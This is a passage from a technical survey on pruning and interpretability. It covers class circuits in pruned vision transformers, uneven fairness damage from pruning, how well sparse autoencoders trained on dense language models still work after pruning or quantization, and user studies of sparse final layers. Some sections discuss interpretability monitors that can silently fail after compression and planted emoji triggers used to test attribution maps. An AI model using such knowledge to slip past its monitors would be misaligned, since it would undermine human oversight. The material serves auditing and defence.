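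Averaged over 100 classes, circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the four Wanda models. The increase was small, but its 95% interval was above zero for all four models. Between 30 and 35 of the 100 classes had smaller circuits after pruning. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits more, by 2.1 percentage points.

Retraining explains only part of the growth. In a separate comparison, the circuits of the retrained dense model were 0.24 points larger than the original's, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58 points. Pruning barely changed how much the circuits of different classes overlapped. Nodes that appeared in at least 90% of the circuits made up 2.7% of all nodes in the dense model and 2.8% to 3.1% in the pruned ones.

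Measured in weights instead of nodes, the circuits are much smaller after pruning, but only because pruning removed weights throughout the model. Their share of the remaining weights rises slightly, from 22.8% in the dense model to 24.2% at 70% sparsity and 24.9% at 90% sparsity. As a share of the original number of weights, the circuits fall to about 7.3% at 70% sparsity and 2.5% at 90%, which is three and nine times fewer weights than in the dense circuits.

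Someone tracing individual connections would still have fewer to follow in a pruned model. But 15% of the nodes is about 11,000, compared with 12 in the string-closing circuit, so nobody could read these circuits by hand in any of the models. The circuits are also somewhat larger than necessary. When Zhang doubled the penalty per node during the search, the dense model's circuits reached the same fidelity with about seven percentage points fewer nodes. Pruned circuits shrank by a similar amount, so this doesn't change the comparison.

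The evidence that pruned models have circuits no smaller than the dense model's is stronger than the evidence that their circuits are larger. Without the limit on normalization, the circuits of the distilled model at 90% sparsity looked 2.3 points smaller than the dense model's, but the interval included zero. When Zhang replaced removed nodes with their activations on other images instead of their average activations, that model's circuits were about the same size as the dense model's. None of the settings Zhang tried produced a clear reduction.

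### Fragile models and misleading maps

Pruned models are also more fragile, which can make their attribution maps look better than they are. A standard test deletes pixels in the order a map ranks them and averages the model's confidence in its original answer during the deletion. A lower average should mean a better map.

The scores improved with pruning, from 0.216 in the dense model to 0.180 at 70% sparsity and 0.084 at 90%. But when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, the scores also fell, from 0.394 to 0.317 and 0.093. The advantage of a real map over a random one shrank from about 0.18 to 0.14 and 0.01. The 90%-sparse model loses confidence when almost any pixels are deleted, so the test barely distinguishes a good map from a random one.

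Switching off nodes had a similar effect. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models at 70% sparsity kept about half, and those at 90% sparsity kept 1% or 2%. This may explain part of the growth in circuits, because a fragile model needs more of its nodes to keep working.

Fragility could also explain some of the gains that Suwal and colleagues found, since they judged maps by how fast accuracy fell as they removed pixels. Comparing their maps with random ones at each level of pruning would show how much of the improvement comes from better maps.

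### Uneven damage across classes and groups

Average accuracy can also hide large changes in what a model gets right. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet at each of several sparsity levels. They tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the average.

| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
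|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold for significance, about 50 classes would pass by chance, so the result at 30% sparsity is weak. The results at higher sparsity are far beyond what chance would produce. At 70% sparsity, average accuracy fell by less than two points, but accuracy on more than a third of the classes changed by an unusual amount. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

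The researchers also looked for individual images on which the most common answer differed between the pruned and dense models. At 90% sparsity, these made up about 10% of the test images. Even the dense models got only 40% of them right. In a study, 85 participants judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and that 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. Some of the apparent damage from pruning is therefore disagreement about images that have no single right answer.

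The damage from pruning matters more when it falls on particular groups of people. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained a model to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Removing 95% of its weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which it wrongly labelled people as blond rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photos and blond women 14%.

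These relative figures make the difference look larger than it is. The false-positive rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to about 4.4% for women. After pruning, the model also missed about 27% of blond women, up from 19%, and about 68% of blond men, up from 63%. So false positives increased more for men, and false negatives increased more for women. An audit therefore has to examine several kinds of error and separate the bias that pruning adds from the bias already in the dense model. *Balancing Act* (2023) proposes measuring the added bias by comparing each group's change in accuracy with the overall change.

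Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. If pruning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\bar{\theta}$, the increase in the error of group $a$ is at most about

$$\|g_a\| \, \|\bar{\theta} - \theta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(H_a)\, \|\bar{\theta} - \theta\|^2.$$

Here $g_a$ is the gradient, which measures how steeply the group's error changes as the weights change, and $\lambda(H_a)$ measures how sharply that slope changes. The distance $\|\bar{\theta} - \theta\|$ is the same for every group, so any difference between groups comes from the other terms. Training reduces the average error, which depends mostly on large groups, so those groups tend to end up with small gradients. A small group can be left with a large gradient, so the same change in the weights raises its error more. $\lambda(H_a)$ tends to be larger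 for groups whose members lie close to the boundary between classes.

The formula gives an upper limit on the damage, so it does not prove that small groups must suffer. But it fits what Tran and colleagues saw in a model that classifies faces by ethnicity. As they removed more weights, accuracy stayed level or rose for the largest group, which made up 42% of the photos, and dropped sharply for the smallest, which made up 7%.

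The method of pruning also matters. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) returned to the celebrity photos. They trained the models for longer and removed weights using a single threshold across the whole network, instead of removing the same share from each layer. Models trained to predict 40 attributes at once lost no accuracy even at 99% sparsity. Their tendency to exaggerate links between attributes, such as sex and wavy hair, hardly grew until more than 90% to 95% of the weights were gone. The dense model's uncertainty helped predict which photos would be classified differently after pruning. Correcting the most uncertain 5% of answers reduced the exaggeration in the sparsest model by 23%.

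*Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) reports an extreme example of a bad pruning method outside image recognition, in a small network that detects attacks on internet-connected devices. The network's first layer has only 192 weights. Removing 80% of the weights from every layer left 38 of them and cut almost half of that layer's filters off from the input. The model's average score across 34 types of traffic fell from 0.542 to 0.271. When Biswas did not prune the first layer, the score fell by only 0.013. Large image networks have much bigger first layers, so this problem cannot explain all of the earlier results, but the experiment shows that some uneven damage is avoidable.

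The same issue arises in speech recognition. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that removing layers from the speech model Whisper can lower its average error while raising the error for the ethnic group it already served worst. The gap between age groups narrowed, but only because results got worse for the better-served group.

### Restoring the weights in a class's circuit

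Pruning harms recognition of some classes more than others, which makes possible a good test of whether class circuits are real. If a circuit contains what the model needs to recognise alligators, removing weights inside it should explain why the pruned model fails on alligators, and restoring those weights should fix the failure.

Zhang removed 70% of DeiT-III's weights in one step, without retraining, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. Damage here means the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to the right class. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the pruned weights from that class's circuit in the original dense model. The restored weights made up about 4% of the weights in the model's blocks.

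Pruning had lowered accuracy on the alligator class from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights returned it to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoration undid 93% of the total damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights inside other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%.

To test whether the circuits contain weights that matter to every class, Zhang restored weights from outside the circuit, matched by layer and by the score that the pruning method had given them. Restoring the circuit's own weights undid 94% of the damage from Wanda, while restoring the same number of matched weights undid 8%.

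A tougher comparison used scores designed to find weights that are important to one class. Restoring the weights chosen by the best score undid about 65% of the damage from either method. Some of the other scores chose weights that, when restored, raised the share of images from other classes that the model assigned to this class by 60 to 88 percentage points. Restoring the class's own circuit raised this share by only 0.1 points, so the model got better at recognising the class without simply predicting it more often.

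This is stronger evidence than a circuit's ability to do its task in isolation, because the search did not use any information about which weights pruning would remove. It shows that the circuits contain connections that matter especially to their classes, but not what those connections compute. That would be very hard to work out, because each circuit has thousands of nodes.

Classes with larger dense circuits also tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The link remained after Zhang controlled for six known factors, including gradients and the distance to the boundary between classes. However, circuit size adds little as a practical warning sign, because it clearly improved predictions for new classes only with magnitude pruning.

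Differences between classes are harder to interpret at 70% sparsity after recovery, because retraining alone changed the accuracy of individual classes about as much as adding pruning changed it further. Studies of uneven damage in finetuned models therefore also need a dense control that is retrained without pruning. Hooker and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their ImageNet experiments because they pruned during training and trained every model from scratch.

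### Why training sparse might work better than pruning

Zhang tested two closely related vision transformers and removed only individual weights, always after dense training. The 100 classes were chosen by hand, and DeiT-B had circuits for only 20 of them. The intervals account for variation between classes but not between training runs or circuit searches. The restoration test covers only the dense models' circuits, so it does not confirm that the pruned models' circuits are equally good.

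Within these limits, the result contrasts sharply with the 16-fold smaller circuits in weight-sparse language models. Zhang hypothesises that when a model is trained with few connections, its computation can form around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that formed without that limit. Wanda and magnitude pruning also score weights without regard to class, so neither method favours weights that would keep the circuits for different classes separate.

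Zhang cites work which found that training convolutional networks to have modular weights made the circuit for each class smaller, although the modules were no more specialised by class. Yan and colleagues also got smaller circuits from an already trained model, but their sparse factorisation adds new units.

The difference may also have other explanations. Gao and colleagues counted edges and Zhang counted nodes, though Drori's node counts suggest that this doesn't fully explain it. The tasks also differ. Closing a string takes a simple rule, while telling an alligator from 999 other classes may need thousands of visual details however the model is trained.

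The retraining in Zhang's study was also short and gentle, so the network had little chance to reorganise. Frankle and Bau gave their networks much more chance to do so and found no gain either, but they counted concept detectors and did not look for circuits. As a direct test, Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch and checking whether its class circuits are smaller.

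## Feature dictionaries applied to pruned language models

An auditor who already has an explanation of a dense model may want to keep using it after the model is pruned, even if pruning doesn't make the model easier to explain. Suppose a developer trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a dense language model, finds a feature that is active when the model writes insecure code, and builds a monitor around it. The developer then removes half the weights and releases the pruned model. The monitor is useful on that model only if the feature still responds to insecure code.

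A developer could train a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the pruned model, but that takes a lot of computing power, and someone has to label the new features. Researchers have therefore tested whether the SAE trained on the original model still works. They run the same text through both models and feed the activations from the same layer into that SAE. It usually reconstructs the pruned model's activations fairly well, especially after pruning with Wanda. But individual features can change a lot, and the usual measures of reconstruction and text prediction can miss this.

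### Perturbation energy

An old SAE should work better if pruning changes the activations less. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, measure the change with a quantity they call perturbation energy. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. Pruning changes the matrix to $W + \Delta W$, so the layer's output shifts by $\Delta W h$. The perturbation energy is the expected squared size of this shift:

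$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W h\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^\top), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top].$$

The second expression can be derived one neuron at a time. When a neuron loses the weights $w_i$, its sum changes by $-\sum_i w_i h_i$, and the expected square of this change is $\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, \mathbb{E}[h_i h_j]$. The averages $\mathbb{E}[h_i h_j]$ are the entries of $\Sigma$, and the trace adds up the results for all the neurons.

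Take the earlier neuron with weights of 0.1 and 0.5, which carry signals of typical sizes 10 and 1. If the signals are uncorrelated and average zero, then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight, which causes a disturbance with energy $0.1^2 \times 100 = 1$. Wanda removes the 0.5 weight, which causes a disturbance with energy $0.5^2 \times 1 = 0.25$, a quarter as much.

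Correlations between signals matter when a neuron loses several weights. If it loses two connections that each contribute about 1 to its sum, adding the squares of their Wanda scores gives $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. But the actual squared change in the sum is $(1+1)^2 = 4$ if the two contributions always rise and fall together, and 0 if they always cancel out. SparseGPT, a slower pruning method, accounts for these correlations and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

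Gupte and colleagues then prove a limit on the damage to the SAE. If its Lipschitz constant is $L$, a shift of size $\|\delta\|$ in the activations moves the SAE's target by $\|\delta\|$ and its output by at most $L\|\delta\|$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$\sqrt{R_{\text{pruned}}} \le \sqrt{R_{\text{dense}}} + (1+L)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $R$ is the SAE's mean squared reconstruction error on each model.

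This is only an upper bound, so the extra error can be small even when the energy is high, because the SAE may reconstruct the shifted activations just as well. Low energy does guarantee that the extra error is small. The bound also covers only the total error, so one important feature could fail while the total barely changes.

The proof also requires $L$ to be finite, which it isn't for the SAEs in the main tests, which come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. These SAEs set a feature to zero whenever it is below a threshold, so a tiny change in the input can make the feature jump from zero to the threshold. The theorem is therefore only a rough guide for them.

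### Tests on four models

Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of four models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, without retraining them. They then tested existing SAEs in four main ways.

The simplest measure is explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Absorption is the share of cases in which a general feature, such as one for words beginning with S, does not activate because a more specific feature, such as one for the word "short", activates instead.

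The other two tests switch features off. In the bias test, a classifier predicts people's professions from the model's activations but has learned to rely on their gender. The researchers switch off the ten features most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In the selectivity test, they switch off the ten features most closely linked to one topic, such as book reviews, and check whether a classifier gets worse at recognising that topic but not others.

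The table shows the averages over all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Better if | Dense | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | higher | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Absorption | lower | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Bias removed | higher | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Selectivity | higher | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Pruning with Wanda lowered the sparse autoencoder's explained variance by only 2%, but selectivity fell by 27%, meaning that switching off its features had a less specific effect. An auditor who checked only the reconstruction would miss this loss.

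Magnitude pruning produced about twice the perturbation energy of the other methods and did the most damage on three of the four measures. The theory explains the difference between Wanda and SparseGPT less well. SparseGPT had slightly lower energy than Wanda in the early, middle and late layers, but the SAEs reconstructed its activations less well and removed less bias. Absorption fell slightly with all three methods, so it showed no damage on average.

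Gupte and colleagues say that magnitude pruning was the worst method on every measure in every layer of this model, but their detailed results include exceptions. In layer 22, for example, the SAE removed more bias after magnitude pruning (0.44) than after Wanda (0.39) or in the dense model (0.40).

In Pythia-70M, magnitude pruning cut explained variance from 0.95 to 0.56, while Wanda cut it only to 0.87. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but milder pattern. Mistral-7B changed little under Wanda, but its results cover only three layers.

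The middle layers were the most sensitive overall. In Gemma-2-2B, the amount of bias removed fell by 57% in the middle layers after magnitude pruning, compared with 34% in the early layers and 18% in the late ones. With Wanda, the reductions were 21%, 13% and 4%, respectively. Yet the middle layers had the lowest perturbation energy. One likely reason is that the formula for perturbation energy assumes each layer's input is unchanged, but in a pruned model the earlier layers have already disturbed the middle layers' inputs. If disturbance simply built up from layer to layer, however, the late layers should be the most sensitive. Gupte and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the pattern.

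They also tried pruning the later layers more than the early ones, with sparsity rising from 20% to 60%. At the same average sparsity, this lowered the perplexity of the Wanda-pruned model from 212 to 148. A perplexity of 212 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 212 equally likely tokens. They did not report whether this also preserved the SAE's features better.

### Good reconstruction in a broken model

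Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, give a more extreme example of how misleading reconstruction can be. They removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda and applied another group's SAE, trained on the dense model. The SAE left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. They concluded that people who prune with Wanda can keep using their existing SAEs, at least at moderate sparsity.

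But pruning had also raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so it was barely a working language model. The SAE's success is therefore weak evidence about models that people would use.

A few very large signals could explain why reconstruction still looked good. If one channel has a standard deviation of about 100 and a hundred other channels each have a standard deviation of about 1, the total variance is about 10,000 + 100. An SAE that reproduces only the large channel then leaves just 100/10,100, or about 1%, of the variance unexplained. Borobia and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits another of their results. When they rescaled every channel to have the same variance and then trained their own SAEs on the same dense model, 37% of the variance remained unexplained.

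These new SAEs actually did better as Wanda damaged the model more. At 60% sparsity, they left only 24% of the variance unexplained, although perplexity had reached 110,751. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning made the activations simpler. If so, they were easier to reconstruct partly because the model had lost most of its ability to predict text. (New SAEs did worse, not better, on Zhang's pruned vision transformers.)

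The results for Gemma 2 2B are more relevant in practice. Pruning 30% of its weights with Wanda raised perplexity from 410 to 489 and the variance that the old SAE left unexplained from 26.7% to 28.3%. At 50% sparsity, these figures were 904 and 37.3%. Even the dense model's perplexity is unusually high, which Borobia and colleagues think is partly because they gave the model only short passages.

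### Feature damage that perplexity misses

Checking that the pruned model still predicts text well would rule out cases like Gemma 3, but it is not enough either. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, found that a model's features can change considerably while its perplexity stays about the same. Quantization rounds weights to store them in fewer bits, whereas pruning removes them. Duan also tested light magnitude pruning for comparison.

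For each SAE feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the original and compressed models on the same tokens. A feature "survives" if the correlation is above 0.9 and is "damaged" if it is below 0.5. Features in between are "degraded".

| Change to Gemma-2-2B | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round to 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
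| Round to 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| Remove 16% of weights | +6.1% | 38.6% | 61.2% | 0.2% |

At 7 bits, the model seemed to have improved, but almost a fifth of its features had degraded. Removing only 16% of the weights degraded most of its features, and the other studies remove up to half the weights or more. Pythia-70M's features were less sensitive, with 61% surviving after magnitude pruning removed 17.5% of its weights, but its perplexity rose more, by 13.5%.

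These percentages depend on the correlation threshold Duan chose. In Pythia-70M at 6 bits, 80% of features had correlations above 0.8, 62% above 0.9 and 44% above 0.95. A feature with a correlation of 0.85 might still be good enough for many purposes. However, correlation ignores changes in scale. A feature that is active on the same tokens but at half its former strength has a correlation of 1, yet a monitor that raises an alarm when the feature exceeds a fixed level would miss many cases.

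The improvement at 7 bits might also be an artefact of the test. Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 459 before any compression, or 46 when Duan gave it more context. Borobia and colleagues measured only 17.7 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on the same collection of text. Still, the general finding requires only that perplexity changed little while many features changed a lot.

Quantization and pruning mostly affected the same features. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap between the features that did not survive 6-bit quantization and those that did not survive pruning was 0.79, where 1 means the two sets are identical. Two random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.37.

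Weak features were the most vulnerable. Only 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. This makes sense because the same disturbance hides a weak signal more easily than a strong one. An auditor could therefore use the dense model to predict which features are most at risk.

### Training a new dictionary

If the old sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks unreliable, the developer can train a new one, but this may not help much. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half the weights in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the model's residual channels, and a new one explained 88.3%. Pruning a quarter of the old SAE's own weights did not change its 86.7% figure.

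The new SAE was not consistently better at separating concepts. One test measures whether researchers can use an SAE to change one fact about something without changing others. The new SAE scored higher when the fact was a city's country (0.64 against 0.58) but lower when it was a Nobel prize winner's country of birth (0.63 against 0.79). The study also covers SAEs for MLP outputs, but those results are hard to trust. The pruned model's loss without any SAE should be the same in every set of measurements, but it is 5.06 in one and 3.13 in the others.

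A new dictionary would be more useful if the developer could copy labels from the old one. Copying labels requires matching each old feature with a new feature that points in almost the same direction. Borobia and colleagues count an old feature as surviving if it and a new feature are each other's closest match and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

| Model and sparsity | Dense perplexity | Magnitude: perplexity | Magnitude: features surviving | Wanda: perplexity | Wanda: features surviving |
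|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 64 | 94 | 73.2% | 286 | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 64 | 333 | 52.1% | 822 | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 60% | 64 | over 1 million | 1.2% | 110,751 | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 410 | 2,359 | 21.3% | 489 | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 51.1% | 53.1 | 71.1% |

More features survived with Wanda than with magnitude pruning in every row. But at 20% and 30% sparsity, Wanda left Gemma 3 with much higher perplexity, meaning it predicted text worse despite keeping more of its features. Either feature survival has little to do with how well a model works, or the matches are misleading.

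### Matches that come from a shared starting point

There is good reason to doubt the matches. SAE training starts from random directions generated from a number called a seed, and changing only the seed changes which features the SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that two SAEs shared 42% of their features in the small model Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in GPT-2, where an average feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs.

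Borobia and colleagues found that SAEs with different seeds shared only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features, even when trained on the same model, and they treat this overlap as background noise. Since 50% to 80% of features matched between lightly pruned models and their dense originals, they argue that these matches must reflect features that survived pruning.

However, we would not expect a pruned model to resemble the dense model more closely than the dense model resembles itself. Two dictionaries of the dense Gemma 3 with different seeds matched on 2.7% of features, so a 67% match between dictionaries of the dense and pruned models probably comes mostly from a shared seed. Borobia and colleagues say that they used seed 0 as the reference for all these comparisons, which suggests that both dictionaries started from the same random directions. Features that moved little during training would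 then match regardless of how pruning had changed the model.

This problem has come up before. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They warn that this probably explains why another group could match features between neighbouring layers.

A shared seed could also explain why rare features survived pruning much better than common ones, which Borobia and colleagues call their most striking result. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. When Wanda removed half of Llama's weights, the figures were 91% and 23%. Borobia and colleagues suggest that rare features depend on more specialised weights, which pruning is less likely to disrupt.

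A feature that is rarely active gets few updates during training, so it stays closer to its starting direction. A shared seed would therefore inflate the matches most for rare features. With different seeds, rare features seem to match less often than common ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that reappeared in at least 95% of other runs were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, while those that reappeared in at most 5% were active on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were the least likely to have a counterpart.

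Duan's experiment avoids this problem because it uses one fixed SAE and needs no matching. Duan also found that common features were more vulnerable, with both pruning and quantization. So Borobia and colleagues may be right about the direction of the effect, although their figures probably exaggerate its size. Duan excluded features active on fewer than one token in a thousand, so the result doesn't cover the rarest features.

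Researchers could test this by training several SAEs from different seeds on both the dense and pruned models, then checking whether features match less often between a dense and a pruned dictionary than between two dense ones. But a missing match would not prove that the pruned model had lost the information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that don't reappear individually often lie in a region of activation space that does reappear, so different SAEs may be describing the same space with different axes.

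### Whether surviving features matter more

Borobia and colleagues concluded that whether a feature survives pruning doesn't predict its causal importance to the model. They switched off features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the dense Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the 100 features with the best matches and 0.696 for the 100 with the worst. The differences were also tiny in the other models.

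The test may have been too insensitive to detect a difference. As Borobia and colleagues describe it, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, then compared the new predictions with the original ones. The measured change therefore includes the damage from the SAE's reconstruction errors, which is the same whichever feature they switch off. That damage is probably large, since these SAEs leave more than a third of the variance unexplained. Only 64 of the 9,216 features are active on any given token, and switching off an inactive feature has no further effect. We would expect almost identical results even if some features mattered much more than others.

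A better test would start from the reconstruction with every feature in place and measure the additional change from removing one feature. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar with groups of features from a single dense model. Removing features that reappeared across seeds did much more harm than removing four times as many features that did not reappear. This shows that a suitable test can detect large differences in importance, but it doesn't show which features survive pruning.

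### What to recheck after compression

An audit of the dense model can tell the auditor what to look for in the pruned one, but the auditor still has to check that its findings hold:

1. Compare the two models on the tasks that matter, using the same text and the same amount of context. A good SAE score means little if the pruned model no longer works.
2. Test every feature that the audit relies on, at the layer where the monitor reads it. The feature should be active on the same tokens and at about the same strength. Weak features deserve the most attention, and rare ones need enough text to trigger them.
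3. Repeat any experiment that switches features off or strengthens them, and look for new side effects. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B lost much more selectivity than explained variance.

If the developer trains a new SAE, someone should check its feature labels against new examples and not just copy them from the closest old features.

The auditor also has to test the pruned model's behaviour, because pruning changes the layers that use a feature as well as those that produce it. A feature for harmful requests could activate exactly as before even though the pruned model no longer refuses them.

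## Studies of people using sparse models

Circuit sizes and feature counts are only proxies for what matters in practice, which is whether a person can predict a model's output, find the cause of an error or fix it. An auditor can have a small circuit or a clearly labelled feature and still be unable to predict what the model will do next. Few studies test these abilities with people, and those that do mostly use image classifiers or very simple models. In these studies, sparsity often helped people predict a model's output or recognise what it was responding to, but people who predicted a model better were not better at noticing its mistakes.

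### A sparse final layer

The image classifier ResNet-50 ends with a layer that turns 2,048 features into a score for each class. Each score is just a weighted sum, so people could follow it if it had fewer terms. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network's features and fitted a new final layer with mostly zero weights. They solved

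$$\min_{\beta}\; \mathcal{L}(\beta) + \lambda\left(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\right),$$

where $\beta$ contains the layer's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the training data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $\alpha$ divides the penalty between the weights' squares and their absolute values. Cutting a weight from 0.01 to 0 saves 0.01 in absolute value but only 0.00005 in half its square. The absolute-value part therefore removes weights that barely help, while the squared part mainly spreads weight across features that carry similar information.

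The researchers repeated this for many values of $\lambda$ and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, the chosen layer used 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. Accuracy fell further on a set of ten kinds of scene, from 83.3% to 77.4%.

A short list of features describes the sparse layer much better than the dense one. When the ImageNet model could use only the ten largest weights for each class, it was 69.8% accurate with the sparse layer and 58.5% with the dense one. However, the layers that compute the features are still dense, so the list shows which features decide the answer but not how the network computes them.

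To test whether this helps people, Wong and colleagues showed participants on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk pictures of five features that the model uses to recognise an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. Participants then chose which of three photos the model would consider most likely to belong to that class. The researchers set 1,000 tasks for each kind of layer, gave each task to five people and combined their answers by a vote weighted by confidence.

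| Photo the model rates highest | Correct with dense layer | Correct with sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| From the unnamed class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| From another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so people learned almost nothing from five of the dense layer's features. With the sparse layer, they usually chose correctly even when the photo the model scored highest showed something else, so they were doing more than recognising the object.

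The sparse layer in this study used about 39 features per class, so participants saw roughly an eighth of them, compared with 0.2% of the dense layer's 2,048. Both layers use the same features, so the gain comes from needing fewer features rather than from having clearer ones. This is still an advantage, because nobody can inspect 2,048 features for every class. However, the researchers used an adversarially trained network because its features are easier to visualize, and the result may be weaker for ordinary networks.

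### Finding the causes of errors

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what had misled the model. For more than 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. Participants saw some of these photos with a picture of the feature responsible, but without the correct label or the model's wrong one. They said the feature was present in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% when the researchers substituted a random feature. In 60.1% of cases, they thought the misleading feature matched the photo better than the top feature for the correct class did.

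This shows that people can understand many of the errors once someone has found the feature responsible. The participants did not have to find that feature themselves, and the test had no dense model for comparison, so it does not show how much sparsity helped.

Another test did compare the two layers. Participants saw six photos from two classes, all of which strongly activated the same feature, and had to describe what the photos had in common. They found a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. Some patterns were part of the background, such as the chain-link fence that the model associated with ballplayers. Adding such patterns to other photos consistently changed the sparse model's answer, but only sometimes changed the dense model's.

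For language models, the researchers looked for faults themselves. They examined a classifier of toxic comments that other developers had trained not to treat the names of religions and other groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the model now treated these names as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments made the sparse model classify 74.4% of them as non-toxic. It also made the original dense model, whose final layer had shown the problem less clearly, classify 62.2% as non-toxic. Examining the sparse model had therefore helped the researchers find a fault in the dense model, which is the one people might use.

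Newer designs have improved the sparse final layer. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet using 0.24% of the layer's weights, and generally better accuracy than the earlier method at the same sparsity. *QPM* (2025) uses the same small number of features for every class, because uneven numbers make some features less general and harder to interpret. Its successor, *CHiQPM* (2025), arranges its explanations in a hierarchy and can give a set of related classes when its prediction is uncertain. The paper describes this only as a possible step towards people and AI complementing each other.

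### Pruning a copy for one image

A sparse final layer changes the model for every input. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) instead prunes a temporary copy of the network for each image it explains, so the deployed model stays dense and loses no accuracy.

Their method first makes thousands of variants of the image by cropping it, changing its colours and hiding parts of it. It runs these through the dense network and records the inputs $X$ to each layer. For a layer with weights $W$, it then looks for sparse weights $\tilde{W}$ that give nearly the same output:

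$$\min_{\tilde{W}} \|\tilde{W}X - WX\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{W}\|_0 \le k,$$

where $k$ is the number of weights the layer may keep. The copy only has to work on this image and its variants, so it can lose far more connections than a model that has to recognise everything. Any existing explanation method can then run on the copy. The most accurate version takes about 16 minutes per image, and a faster one takes 3 to 23 seconds.

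To test whether the explanations were correct, the researchers planted faults in a ResNet-50 by training it to give a particular wrong answer when a photo contained a particular emoji. For example, it learned to label a red wolf as a goose when one emoji was present. A good attribution map should rank the emoji's pixels above the rest. The score is the probability that a random emoji pixel ranks above a random pixel from elsewhere in the photo, so a random map would score 50%.

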